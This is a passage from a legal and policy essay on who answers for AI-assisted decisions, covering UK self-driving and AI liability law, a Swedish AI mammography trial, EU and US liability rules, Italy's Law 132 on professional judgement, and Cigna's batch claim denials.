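A company that hides or falsifies safety information commits a crime, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously hurt. The manager it nominated as responsible for that information can also be prosecuted. The Act restricts marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it cannot. HeartWise's brochure similarly contradicted its defence in court. Official inspectors will investigate incidents to improve safety rather than to assign blame, as air accident investigators do.

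An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not need to prove a mistake in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

The scheme depends on detailed regulations and is not yet fully in force. In June 2025 the government announced that it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no user-in-charge can rely on the immunity until then. The government also said that small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services could begin from spring 2026 under a separate permit system.

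### Two ways of naming a company

Both schemes identify a responsible company before anyone is hurt and require it to meet conditions before it can start. This avoids the problem at the Hartford arena, where several firms had worked on the roof and each could blame another after it fell. But the British scheme gives an injured person much more help, because she only has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself. A patient in Utah may face the same difficulty of proof as Joshua Sampson's widow.

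The schemes also measure safety differently. Utah has so far relied mainly on how often doctors agree with the system. That measure misses mistakes that the doctors and the system share, and it counts against the system when it is right and the doctor is wrong. Britain's principles concern how safely the vehicles drive, which is closer to what the public cares about. Utah also plans to collect evidence on patients' health, but mostly in later phases.

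British law is also clearer about what the remaining person is responsible for. The Act specifies which duties the user-in-charge keeps and frees him from responsibility for the rest. Utah leaves a doctor's name on a prescription she may not have seen. It protects her from discipline, but it is unclear whether it protects her from a lawsuit.

### Whether a liable company is enough

The argument for human responsibility began with the complaint that AI can take away a professional's choice and unfairly leave her liable. British law addresses this directly by giving people immunity for driving they did not do and holding the company that profits from the software responsible instead.

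People still make decisions under such a scheme, but earlier. Engineers and managers decide whether a car is ready for public roads, and they can take months to study the test results and can delay the launch. They have more of a real choice than a radiologist who must sign a draft within seconds. The nominated manager can also be asked to explain what the company told the regulator. Because the law has chosen in advance who must answer, this is not one of the responsibility gaps that Danaher would welcome. Brownsword could probably accept the scheme, since people who no longer drive or queue for repeat prescriptions still have many other choices to make.

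On the other view, the schemes abandon the argument, because reasons for trusting a system are not reasons for a particular decision. Suppose an elderly woman in Utah takes a blood thinner and has recently started to fall at home. The system's questions don't cover falls, and it renews the drug. She falls again and bleeds into her brain. Doctronic could produce the log and show that the system's error rate was lower than that of most doctors, but it could not explain why the benefit of the drug still outweighed the risk for her, because nobody had considered it. A doctor who renewed the prescription could at least be asked why, although one clearing a queue might have no better answer.

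A company is also less fully answerable than a person. It can treat damages as a cost of business, and its owners can wind it up, as Aker did with the firm that built the Sleipner platform. The managers who approved the system may have left by the time a court hears the case. Licensing conditions and insurance partly protect the victim's compensation, but they do not give the victim an explanation.

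The better answer depends on what each decision involves. Almost everyone wants a car to get them there safely without hurting anybody, and few passengers want reasons for each change of lane. If the cars prove safer than careful drivers, keeping a person responsible for every manoeuvre would lead to more deaths and protect little that people value about making their own choices. The British scheme therefore removes human decisions where the case for them is weakest, and keeps people answerable for the decision to put the car on the road.

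Prescriptions are harder. Most renewals of a blood pressure tablet are routine, but some conceal a choice about treatment that depends on what the patient wants. A man who has taken an antidepressant for six years may be well enough to stop but afraid to. Utah requires a doctor for any change to his treatment but lets the system continue it without one, although continuing is also a treatment decision. The system would have to recognise that he needs to talk to a doctor, and a doctor would need time to talk to him. Oskowitz told Perrone that he imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can now. If that leaves them only a minute or two for each patient the system refers, they will be approving its work in cases the state meant to reserve for their judgement.

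## Whether existing liability law is enough: the English legal statement of 2026

Parliament wrote new liability rules for self-driving cars, but English courts will have to decide most other claims about AI under existing law. Few such claims have reached them. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms to explain how that law applies. The taskforce concluded that courts can resolve most of these disputes without a special statute.

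Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issued the statement. Six barristers drafted it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind any court, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Part of the taskforce's job is to promote the use of English law for new technology, so it had some reason to find English law adequate.

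### Who can be liable for an AI system

The taskforce confirms that an AI system is not a legal person, so a patient cannot sue it and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. A hospital is vicariously liable only if a staff member used the AI carelessly.

Non-delegable duties fill part of this gap. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that the taskforce did not discuss them in its consultation draft but added them to the final version. If an NHS trust uses a diagnostic tool on its patients, it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. The trust would have to compensate the patient and could then claim a contribution from the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use. The outcome is less certain if the developer was careful too, because a non-delegable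 duty does not usually guarantee a good result.

Developers and their customers usually settle who bears a loss in their contracts. Where there is no contract, negligence law applies. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The maker of a general-purpose model is usually not liable when someone else uses it in a way that was unforeseeable or poorly tested. The distinction is reasonable, because a company that sells tumour-detection software knows what harm its mistakes can cause. But makers of general chatbots know that doctors and lawyers use them at work, so it will become harder for them to call that use unforeseeable.

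The taskforce's example of a misread scan differs from the Alabama court's approach to HeartWise. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that the developer of a scan-reading application may owe the patient a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would have trouble spotting them and that the errors would cause harm. On this approach, the case against the developer is stronger when radiologists are less able to catch mistakes. The drafters cite *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a 1995 Canadian case about a ruptured breast implant. The manufacturer could not rely on the surgeon to warn the patient, because it had not told the surgeon what it knew about ruptures.

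The taskforce also thinks greater autonomy strengthens the case against the companies involved. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The drafters compare AI to a child. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous usually remains liable even though the child chose to play with it.

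The exception for unforeseeable acts could undermine this rule, because the taskforce defines AI partly by how hard its output is to predict. Matthias argued that this unpredictability creates a responsibility gap. English law has a partial answer. As Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, the defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. The developer of a tumour detector can foresee that it will miss some tumours, even if nobody could have predicted that it would miss a particular one. A gap remains if the system fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

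### Negligent for using AI, and for not using it

Professionals can be negligent in how they use AI. The taskforce's examples include relying on a tool without first investigating it, failing to test it, and putting a client's secrets into an insecure system. The conduct of the lawyers in *Ayinde* would fit on this list. Professionals must also understand their tools. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), if a doctor doesn't understand an AI system well enough, that will support an argument that she could not have used it with reasonable care.

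More surprisingly, professionals may be negligent for not using AI at all. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's three examples:

- A radiologist does without a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost.
- An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions.
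- A solicitor does not tell a client that AI could help to review a large volume of documents.

The test, which Legal Futures quotes, is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in that context. This applies an old principle, under which a surgeon who refused to use X-rays would have been negligent long before computers could read them.

The auditor's case is the easiest because nobody could read all the transactions, so the software does not replace anyone's judgement. The solicitor only has to raise the possibility, and the client can still refuse. The radiologist's case is the hardest because she already examines the images herself, and the software's reading may differ from hers.

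### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on whether AI can improve the reading of scans comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image.

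Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a difference of 67 for every 1,000 women with cancer. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so false alarms were no more common in the AI group. The radiologists also had less reading to do.

The trial gives less support to the claim that AI prevents harm. The researchers counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% difference that could easily be due to chance. AI may therefore have found many cancers that would not have caused symptoms for some years. Finding them early may still save lives, but the trial did not measure deaths.

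### When declining the tool becomes a breach

Suppose an English hospital continues to have two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and they miss a woman's cancer. The court would apply the professional practice test (the Bolam test) and ask whether a responsible body of radiologists still accepts that way of working. Since the 1997 decision in *Bolitho*, the court can reject even a widely held professional opinion if it has no logical basis. A hospital therefore could not defend an outdated practice forever by showing that other hospitals also followed it.

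At present the hospital could give logical reasons for waiting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's software on nearly 116,000 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. The software found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image. But the researchers also ran the software on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect their care. These images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the software flagged an image. A hospital that installed the software without checking the threshold could have been negligent.

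Berz would expect doctors to use a tool, or explain why they did not, once regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors know what data the developer trained it on, which patients it suits and where it performs poorly. NICE recommends treatments and technology to the NHS. Better average performance alone would not create a duty to use the tool. Good explanations for not using it would be that it was unavailable, that the patient had refused or that her case was outside what the developer had designed it for, but a general unease about AI would not be enough.

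This is a sensible reading of English law, and it gives a doctor a fairly clear date from which she has to justify herself. Berz is less convincing when she argues that a claimant would have to show that the AI was better than the particular doctor, since a system that beats the average radiologist may not beat an excellent one. A hospital chooses a screening method for all its patients and radiologists, so it should consider average performance. Berz's other concern, that a good average can hide poor results for a minority, is more persuasive. The NHS researchers looked for this and found no systematic differences between demographic groups.

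The taskforce's example of the radiologist also makes the choice to use AI sound more like her own than it is. A radiologist employed by an NHS trust does not buy software, and she could not have introduced the Swedish system alone, because it changed the number of people who read each image. If doing without AI becomes negligent, the failure will usually be the trust's. It would be unfair to hold the radiologist liable unless she had the tool and chose not to use it.

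### What freedom to disagree remains

A duty to use a tool does not include a duty to obey it. In screening, a radiologist who never rejected an alarm would do a great deal of harm, because few women have cancer. In Berz's example, a test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a group where 1% have the disease. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and the test flags nine of them along with about 89 of the 990 healthy women. Only 9 of the 98 alarms are correct, so the radiologist will have good reason to reject most of them.

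Berz would require a doctor to follow a recommendation only if she could find out, in medical terms, why the system made it. A mark on a mammogram largely meets this condition, because the radiologist can look at the spot, compare it with earlier images and decide whether it worries her. But the risk score in the Swedish trial determined whether a second radiologist would look at the mammogram at all, and the first radiologist cannot tell from a low score what a colleague would have noticed. The people who chose the scoring system and its threshold are better placed to answer for that part of the process.

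Doctors can also be negligent for following AI. Berz thinks relying on an endorsed system is usually reasonable, but not if its answer contradicts the patient's symptoms or if it hasn't been tested on similar patients. When a mistake could be fatal and the system gives no reason for its answer, the doctor may have to order another test.

On paper, the law treats agreeing and disagreeing with the AI alike, since both require a reason. Lawsuits may treat them differently, since participants in the *NEJM AI* experiment were hardest on radiologists who had missed what the AI found. Medical Brief describes another American experiment, in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had worked with AI and missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought she had breached her duty if she had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if she had reviewed it twice. A second review may protect radiologists,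 but it takes the time that the AI was supposed to save.

Written records can help correct this imbalance if doctors explain their decision both when they accept the AI's advice and when they reject it. If a hospital asked for reasons only when a doctor rejected the advice, accepting it would be quicker. Clyde & Co recommends that doctors who use chatbots record why they agreed with the output and how they applied it to the patient. Such a note would protect the doctor in court and would be hard to write without thinking about the case.

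### Proving that AI would have made a difference

Even if the hospital was negligent in not using AI, the woman whose cancer it missed would have to prove that AI would probably have found it. English courts normally require a probability of more than 50%. In the Swedish trial, screening without AI missed 262 of every 1,000 cancers, and screening with AI found 67 more. If AI-supported screening also found every cancer that two radiologists would have found, it would have caught 67 of the 262, or about 26%. Interval cancers fell by only 12%, and in the NHS study the software flagged 25% of the interval cancers. All three percentages are below 50%, so she would lose on these statistics alone.

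She may be able to offer better evidence than the averages. The hospital should still have her mammogram, so an expert could run the software on it and see whether it raises an alarm. The taskforce expects such experiments to fill many gaps in the evidence. For a fair test, the expert would need the version of the software available when she had her scan, set to the threshold the hospital would have used. The woman would also have to show that a radiologist would have acted on the alarm and that earlier treatment would probably have changed the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected a claim by a man whose late cancer diagnosis had reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis.

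The duty to use AI is therefore much narrower in practice than the taskforce's examples suggest. Hospitals could miss thousands of cancers that AI would have found, yet hardly any patient could prove that hers was one of them. Negligence courts usually can't act on an average improvement, though regulators and screening programmes can.

In a case about a wrong AI answer, nobody may be able to reproduce the answer the doctor relied on, because a chatbot may give a different one each time. If the hospital or developer should have kept a record and did not, the court can treat the patient's evidence more generously. Berz cites a case in which the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required.

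The taskforce also suggests two exceptions to the usual rule on causation. The first comes from *Fairchild*, a 2002 case about workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. Scientists could not establish which exposure had caused a worker's cancer, so the House of Lords allowed him to claim against any employer who had negligently increased the risk. The taskforce sees no reason why courts could not extend this to AI. Berz is more doubtful, because the Supreme Court has since treated *Fairchild* as a narrow exception and refused to relax the rule more widely. Her caution seems justified, because experts can often test even an opaque AI system in a way that they could not test the origin of an asbestos cancer.

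The other exception suits AI better. When several parties have each been careless and together caused a single injury, a patient may only have to show that one of them materially contributed to it. Suppose a developer did not test its software properly, a trust did not train its staff and a radiologist approved the result too quickly. The patient may be unable to prove that any one of these failures alone would have injured her. Under this approach, none of the three could escape liability by blaming the other two. Mishcon de Reya notes that English courts already use it in some clinical negligence cases and that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it as a more general principle.

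### The gap for software

The taskforce itself acknowledges a gap in product liability. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it covers goods, and software on its own probably does not count. Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might be a product, while a chatbot that a doctor consults might not be. A patient's rights could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought the software inside a machine or subscribed to it online.

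This matters most when the doctor acted reasonably and the AI was wrong. The claim against the doctor fails, and the patient has to claim against the developer instead, usually by proving that the developer was careless. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the 1987 Act, and in July Clyde & Co expected a public consultation later in the year. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* proposes a national deliberation on medical liability for AI, which suggests that the people most likely to face these claims consider the question unsettled.

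### The European directives

The European Union has extended product liability to software through Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. The directive does not bind the United Kingdom.

Under the directive, a company is liable for injuries that its defective AI software causes. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the court can also presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. These rules would have helped Joshua Sampson's widow, who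 had no way to find out whether HeartWise's protocols were sound.

Under another provision, the company's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else's mistake also contributed to the harm. A radiologist's signature on a defective draft would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer might recover some of the money from the radiologist or her hospital. A clause saying the doctor makes the final decision would therefore protect a developer in Europe much less than it protected HeartWise.

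The patient still has to show a defect, and one mistake does not prove it. Even with AI, screening in Sweden missed 195 of every 1,000 cancers, so a system that misses a cancer may still be working as well as anyone could expect. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection for people who are physically harmed with JPMorgan's decision to make clients bear any losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not help a client who loses a court case because of faulty legal software either.

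A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission put forward in 2022, would have made negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters less for professionals than it may appear, because the proposal did not cover harm caused by a person who had merely taken an AI system's advice into account. The Commission assumed that such cases were no harder than ordinary ones. Berz disagrees, because a doctor may be unable to examine advice she has to take responsibility for.

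The idea of EU rules on AI liability may return. In October, amid renewed calls for legislation, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

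### California's AB 316 and the RISE Act

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. This is close to the English taskforce's view that a system's autonomy does not normally release the people behind it from liability. AB 316 makes the rule more certain, but it does not distinguish between a developer who designed the system and a nurse who had to use it, so a court would have to do that when dividing fault between them.

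In June 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a bill that would instead protect AI developers, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would give developers immunity from civil claims over mistakes their systems make when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use the systems in their work for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical descriptions of its model, tell professionals about its known limitations and errors, and update this information within 30 days of discovering a new type of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

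The RISE Act is based on the reasonable idea that a professional who knows a tool's weaknesses can decide when to trust it. The pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash had no such information about MCAS. But a published description helps mainly in deciding whether to adopt a system. A radiologist might learn from it that the software misses one tumour in five, but not whether it has missed one in the scan in front of her. Berz asks for both kinds of information before she would require a doctor to rely on AI, whereas the RISE Act would release the developer from liability after it had supplied only the first.

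The American Medical Association wants nearly the opposite, with doctors shielded from liability and manufacturers held liable. If a state shielded doctors and Congress shielded developers, a patient injured by a system that her doctor had used as intended might be able to sue only the hospital.

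## Laws that reserve professional judgement to people: Italy, California and Illinois

Liability rules settle who pays after an AI system has caused harm. Rules that reserve decisions for certain people apply earlier, by limiting who may decide. Legislatures used to write such rules to keep unqualified people out of medicine and the courts, and some have now written them to exclude software.

Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 covers doctors, judges, public officials and the "intellectual professions", such as law, accountancy and engineering. It took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Finanza e Fisco's *Legge n. 132/2025. Intelligenza artificiale nelle professioni solo di supporto* (2025).

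### What Law 132 reserves

Article 13 of *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) covers most professionals. Its first paragraph allows them to use AI only for activities that are instrumental to their work or support it, and the intellectual work that the client hired them for must prevail. The second requires them to give the client clear, simple and complete information about the AI systems they use, to protect the trust between them.

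In *Alcune note su intelligenza artificiale e professioni intellettuali* (2025), the legal scholar Angela Fabiano connects these rules with Italy's Civil Code of 1942. She explains that the Code treats a contract for intellectual work as a special kind of self-employment contract, which clients make because the professional has knowledge they lack. It also requires professionals to do the work personally, though they may use assistants under their own direction and responsibility. Article 13 extends much the same idea to software. Fabiano sees the article as the latest step in a long "industrialisation" of the professions. Since the 1990s, Italian law has let professionals practise through companies and networks, which changed how they work but left the idea of a professional intact.

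Article 7(5) allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but the decision "is always left to" members of the medical profession. Patients have a right to know that AI is in use. FNOMCeO, the national doctors' federation, told its local presidents about the law in *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025). It put Article 7 under the heading "Atto medico" (medical act), a phrase missing from the article's own title. The federation evidently saw the article as protecting work that belongs to doctors.

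The article does not define "the decision", and medical work involves many decisions. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, software chose which images a second radiologist would read, but a radiologist still decided whether to recall each woman. An Italian hospital using the same system could argue that it left the decision to a doctor. Article 7(5) also treats diagnosis and treatment alike, although Parsons and Rodman made a much stronger case for leaving treatment decisions to doctors than for leaving diagnosis to them.

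Article 15 of the Italian law is more precise and reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organising the courts, simplifying judicial work and handling administration. Even so, when a judge asks software to summarise 2,000 pages of evidence, the software selects the facts she sees. Judges must give reasons for their rulings that an appeal court can examine, but they could use software to write those reasons.

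Article 14 requires respect for a public official's power to decide and makes the official solely responsible for any measure prepared with AI. An official with a heavy caseload could easily be responsible for decisions over which they had little real control.

### The implementing decrees

Law 132 left much of the detail to the government. On 10 June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees (Ferrari, 2026). The first received final approval on 4 August, according to Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026). Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* reports that this decree took effect on 23 October as Legislative Decree 179.

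The decree gives national professional bodies six months to require a minimum number of hours of AI training, and gives ministries a year to revise the official parameters for professional fees (professione Architetto, *IA, cosa cambia per i professionisti con il Dlgs*, 2026). The new parameters must take account of the AI system's risk class (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, l’impatto sui compensi professionali degli avvocati*, 2026). A risk class reflects the harm a system might do, so it is a poor measure of how much of the thinking the professional did.

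The decree also bars AI from deciding whom to hire, discipline or dismiss, according to Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale non può decidere chi assumere sanzionare o licenziare* (2026). Under the draft that went to Parliament in July, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), a person with the necessary powers would make the final decision. That person could re-examine the basis of the system's assessment and depart from its result, giving reasons. The employee could demand an explanation of the system's part in the decision. A dismissal based solely on automated processing would be void.

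This wording is close to a test of whether the person could really have decided otherwise, which Article 13 lacks. It still has a weakness, because a manager who can re-examine an assessment might not do so.

The second draft decree, number 418, covers police use of AI and civil and criminal liability (Orlando and Zampone, 2026, in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*). Law 132 requires the government to make criminal liability take account of how much control a person actually had over the system. It also requires rules on the burden of proof that would help injured people claim compensation. The government had until October 2026 to issue the decree, with a possible 60-day extension. The provision on criminal liability would protect someone in Elish's moral crumple zone better than anything in Article 13.

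### What "prevailing" measures

While the law was still a bill, Italy's confederation of liberal professions asked Parliament to specify which activities count as instrumental and how far human work must prevail, but Parliament specified neither. Fabiano calls the result terse and perhaps a little hasty.

Suppose a company asks an accountant whether it can claim a tax credit for developing a new product. AI drafts 18 of the 20 pages of her opinion in five minutes. Without AI, the opinion would have taken her 20 hours.

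A careful accountant reads the project records and concludes that some of the work was routine testing, which does not qualify. She tells the software what to argue and checks every ruling it cites, which takes her six hours in all. A hasty accountant pastes in the client's email, rewrites the first and last pages and sends the opinion after 20 minutes. The possible measures of "prevailing" treat them as follows:

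| Measure | Careful accountant | Hasty accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pages she wrote | 10% | 10% |
| Her time as a share of her time plus the software's | 99% | 80% |
| Her time as a share of the 20 hours needed without AI | 30% | 2% |
| Who approved the conclusion | She did | She did |
| Who worked out the conclusion | She did | The software |

If the test counts pages, both accountants are in breach. If it compares their time with the software's, both comply, and so would almost anyone, because software is so fast that six minutes of skimming would be enough to prevail. If it compares their time with the hours the work used to take, both are in breach, and the careful accountant would be penalised for being efficient. If it requires only that they approve the conclusion, both comply.

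Value is harder to calculate. The client mainly wants to know whether the claim is safe, so the two pages that answer this may be worth more than the other 18. But if the software found the one ruling the answer depends on, it may have contributed the most value, even to the careful accountant's opinion. Comparing costs doesn't help either, because five minutes of computing costs almost nothing, so her labour would always prevail.

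The two accountants differ only in the last row of the table, and the text gives some support for using that row as the test. It says that the intellectual work that forms the object of the contract must prevail. A client who orders a tax opinion is buying a judgement on his own case, so the accountant has to make that judgement. On this reading, the careful accountant complies even though AI drafted 90% of the document, while the hasty one would be in breach even if AI had drafted only 40%, as long as that 40% contained the reasoning.

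This reading fits the commentary on Article 13 in *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto del lavoro*, where Ingrao and Marinelli conclude that AI may help human intellectual work but never replace it. It also fits Gardner's view of responsibility as giving an account of oneself, because only the careful accountant can explain why routine testing did not qualify.

Article 13 could be read more strictly, because it also limits AI to instrumental and supporting activities. If drafting a legal argument goes beyond support, the careful accountant breaches the article too. That would be odd, since accountants have long let trainees draft opinions under their direction.

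It is hard to prove who worked out the conclusion, because the two opinions may look the same. A client or a disciplinary body would need the accountant's notes and her instructions to the software. Article 13 does not require her to keep them, though the Italian engineers' committee recommended that its own members keep similar records.

### A breach without a penalty

Article 13 sets no penalty, so a client or professional body has to rely on older law. The omission looks deliberate, because Law 132 creates penalties elsewhere. For example, spreading a deceptive AI-generated image that harms someone carries one to five years in prison.

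If the hasty accountant's opinion is wrong and the tax authority reclaims the credit, the client can sue her for failing to perform the contract with proper care. Her breach of Article 13 would strengthen his case, but he could probably win without it. If the opinion is right, he has lost nothing. He might ask for part of the fee back, arguing that he paid for her judgement and did not get it, but he would have trouble showing how much less the opinion was worth without it.

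He would also struggle to have the contract declared void. Since 2007, Italy's highest civil court has distinguished rules about whether a contract is valid from rules about how the parties must behave. Breaking a rule of behaviour usually leads to damages rather than making the contract void, and Article 13 reads mostly like a rule of behaviour. Article 13 therefore has the least effect when an opinion is correct but involved no human judgement, which is the case older law did not already cover.

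A professional body can discipline a member even when nobody has suffered a loss. The Milan court that dealt with a lawyer's invented citations used this route when it sent its ruling to the bar association. But the professional body has to learn of the breach first, and clients rarely see how an accountant works. The duty to inform clients could help. Ingrao and Marinelli read it as requiring the professional both to disclose that she uses AI and to explain this clearly, so a clause full of technical terms would not be enough. Even a clear explanation of the system, however, may leave the client unaware that nobody checked its reasoning.

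Their chapter describes Law 132 as largely a set of principles that still needs practical tools. It warns that Italy may write European principles into its law without giving anyone a way to check compliance. This warning applies especially to Article 13.

### Does Article 13 add anything to EU law?

Article 3(5) of Law 132 appears to contradict Article 13. It provides that the law creates no obligations beyond those the EU AI Act imposes for AI systems and general-purpose models. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, sorts AI systems by risk and requires human oversight of high-risk ones. A program that drafts tax opinions is not normally high-risk. The AI Act does not require an accountant to tell her client that she uses such a program or to ensure that her own work predominates over the program's, but Article 13 requires both.

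One solution is to read Article 3(5) as covering only duties attached to AI systems. Article 13 would then fall outside it, because it governs the relationship between a professional and a client, which is largely a matter for national law. The government's report on the bill, which Fabiano quotes, supports this reading, since the bill's stated aim was to accompany the European rules in the areas left to domestic law.

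Alternatively, Article 13 might only restate what professionals already owed their clients, such as doing the work personally, which would explain why it sets no penalty. This reading is less convincing for the duty to inform, which not every professional body recognises, as the American engineers' ethics board showed.

The first reading is better, but a professional facing discipline could challenge it. Law 132 requires courts to interpret it consistently with the AI Act, which, according to its first recital, is meant to prevent national restrictions on using AI that the Act does not authorise. A court that gave weight to this might read "prevailing" narrowly and accept any genuine review by the professional.

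Fabiano cites the jurist G. Barone, who objected to the whole approach when the law was still a bill. Barone warned that it could be outdated from its first day and leave Italy further behind in technology. The vague wording of Article 13 may keep it from becoming outdated, because courts can reinterpret "prevailing" as software improves, whereas a list of permitted tasks would soon be out of date. But professionals have to guess what the word means until courts interpret it.

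### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In the United States, health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. By March 2023, many states allowed only doctors to make such refusals. That month, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

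A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and set aside the claims that did not match. A doctor then signed the refusals in batches. Former Cigna doctors told reporters that they signed without opening patients' files, and one said that submitting 50 refusals took ten seconds.

The company could not have refused so many claims this cheaply if its doctors had read the files. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals took 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months.

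One refusal concerned a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The patient, himself a doctor, appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually found that the test had been necessary. According to a company document, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and approves many claims automatically. It also said that the system only matches codes, does not use AI, and reviews claims after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.

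This reply is partly reasonable, since comparing two codes may require no medical judgement and a doctor who spent five minutes on each mismatch might add little. But then a doctor's signature gives patients the false impression that the doctor has considered their case. Patients who have already had the treatment also still have to pay for it. If PxDx uses no AI, a simple matching program was enough to reduce a reserved decision to a formality. Doctors would be even more tempted to sign a more accurate system's refusals without looking, because fewer of them would be wrong.

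Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had let an algorithm do work that their insurance plans assigned to doctors. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead.

### California's SB 1120

California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. State law already allowed only a licensed doctor, or another licensed clinician competent in the relevant field, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The new law adds that AI and other software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Insurers may still use software to help with reviews, but the software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. State regulators can inspect it.

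The law also requires the clinician to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Nobody could do this in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor who signed refusals the way the former Cigna doctors described would break the law even if every refusal were correct. Article 7(5) of the Italian law leaves the decision to a doctor without specifying what she must consider.

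Software may still approve care without a clinician. This difference makes sense because a mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can harm the patient. California also requires an insurer to give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the clinician responsible for a refusal. The doctor can then ask for reasons, which makes the clinician answerable in practice.

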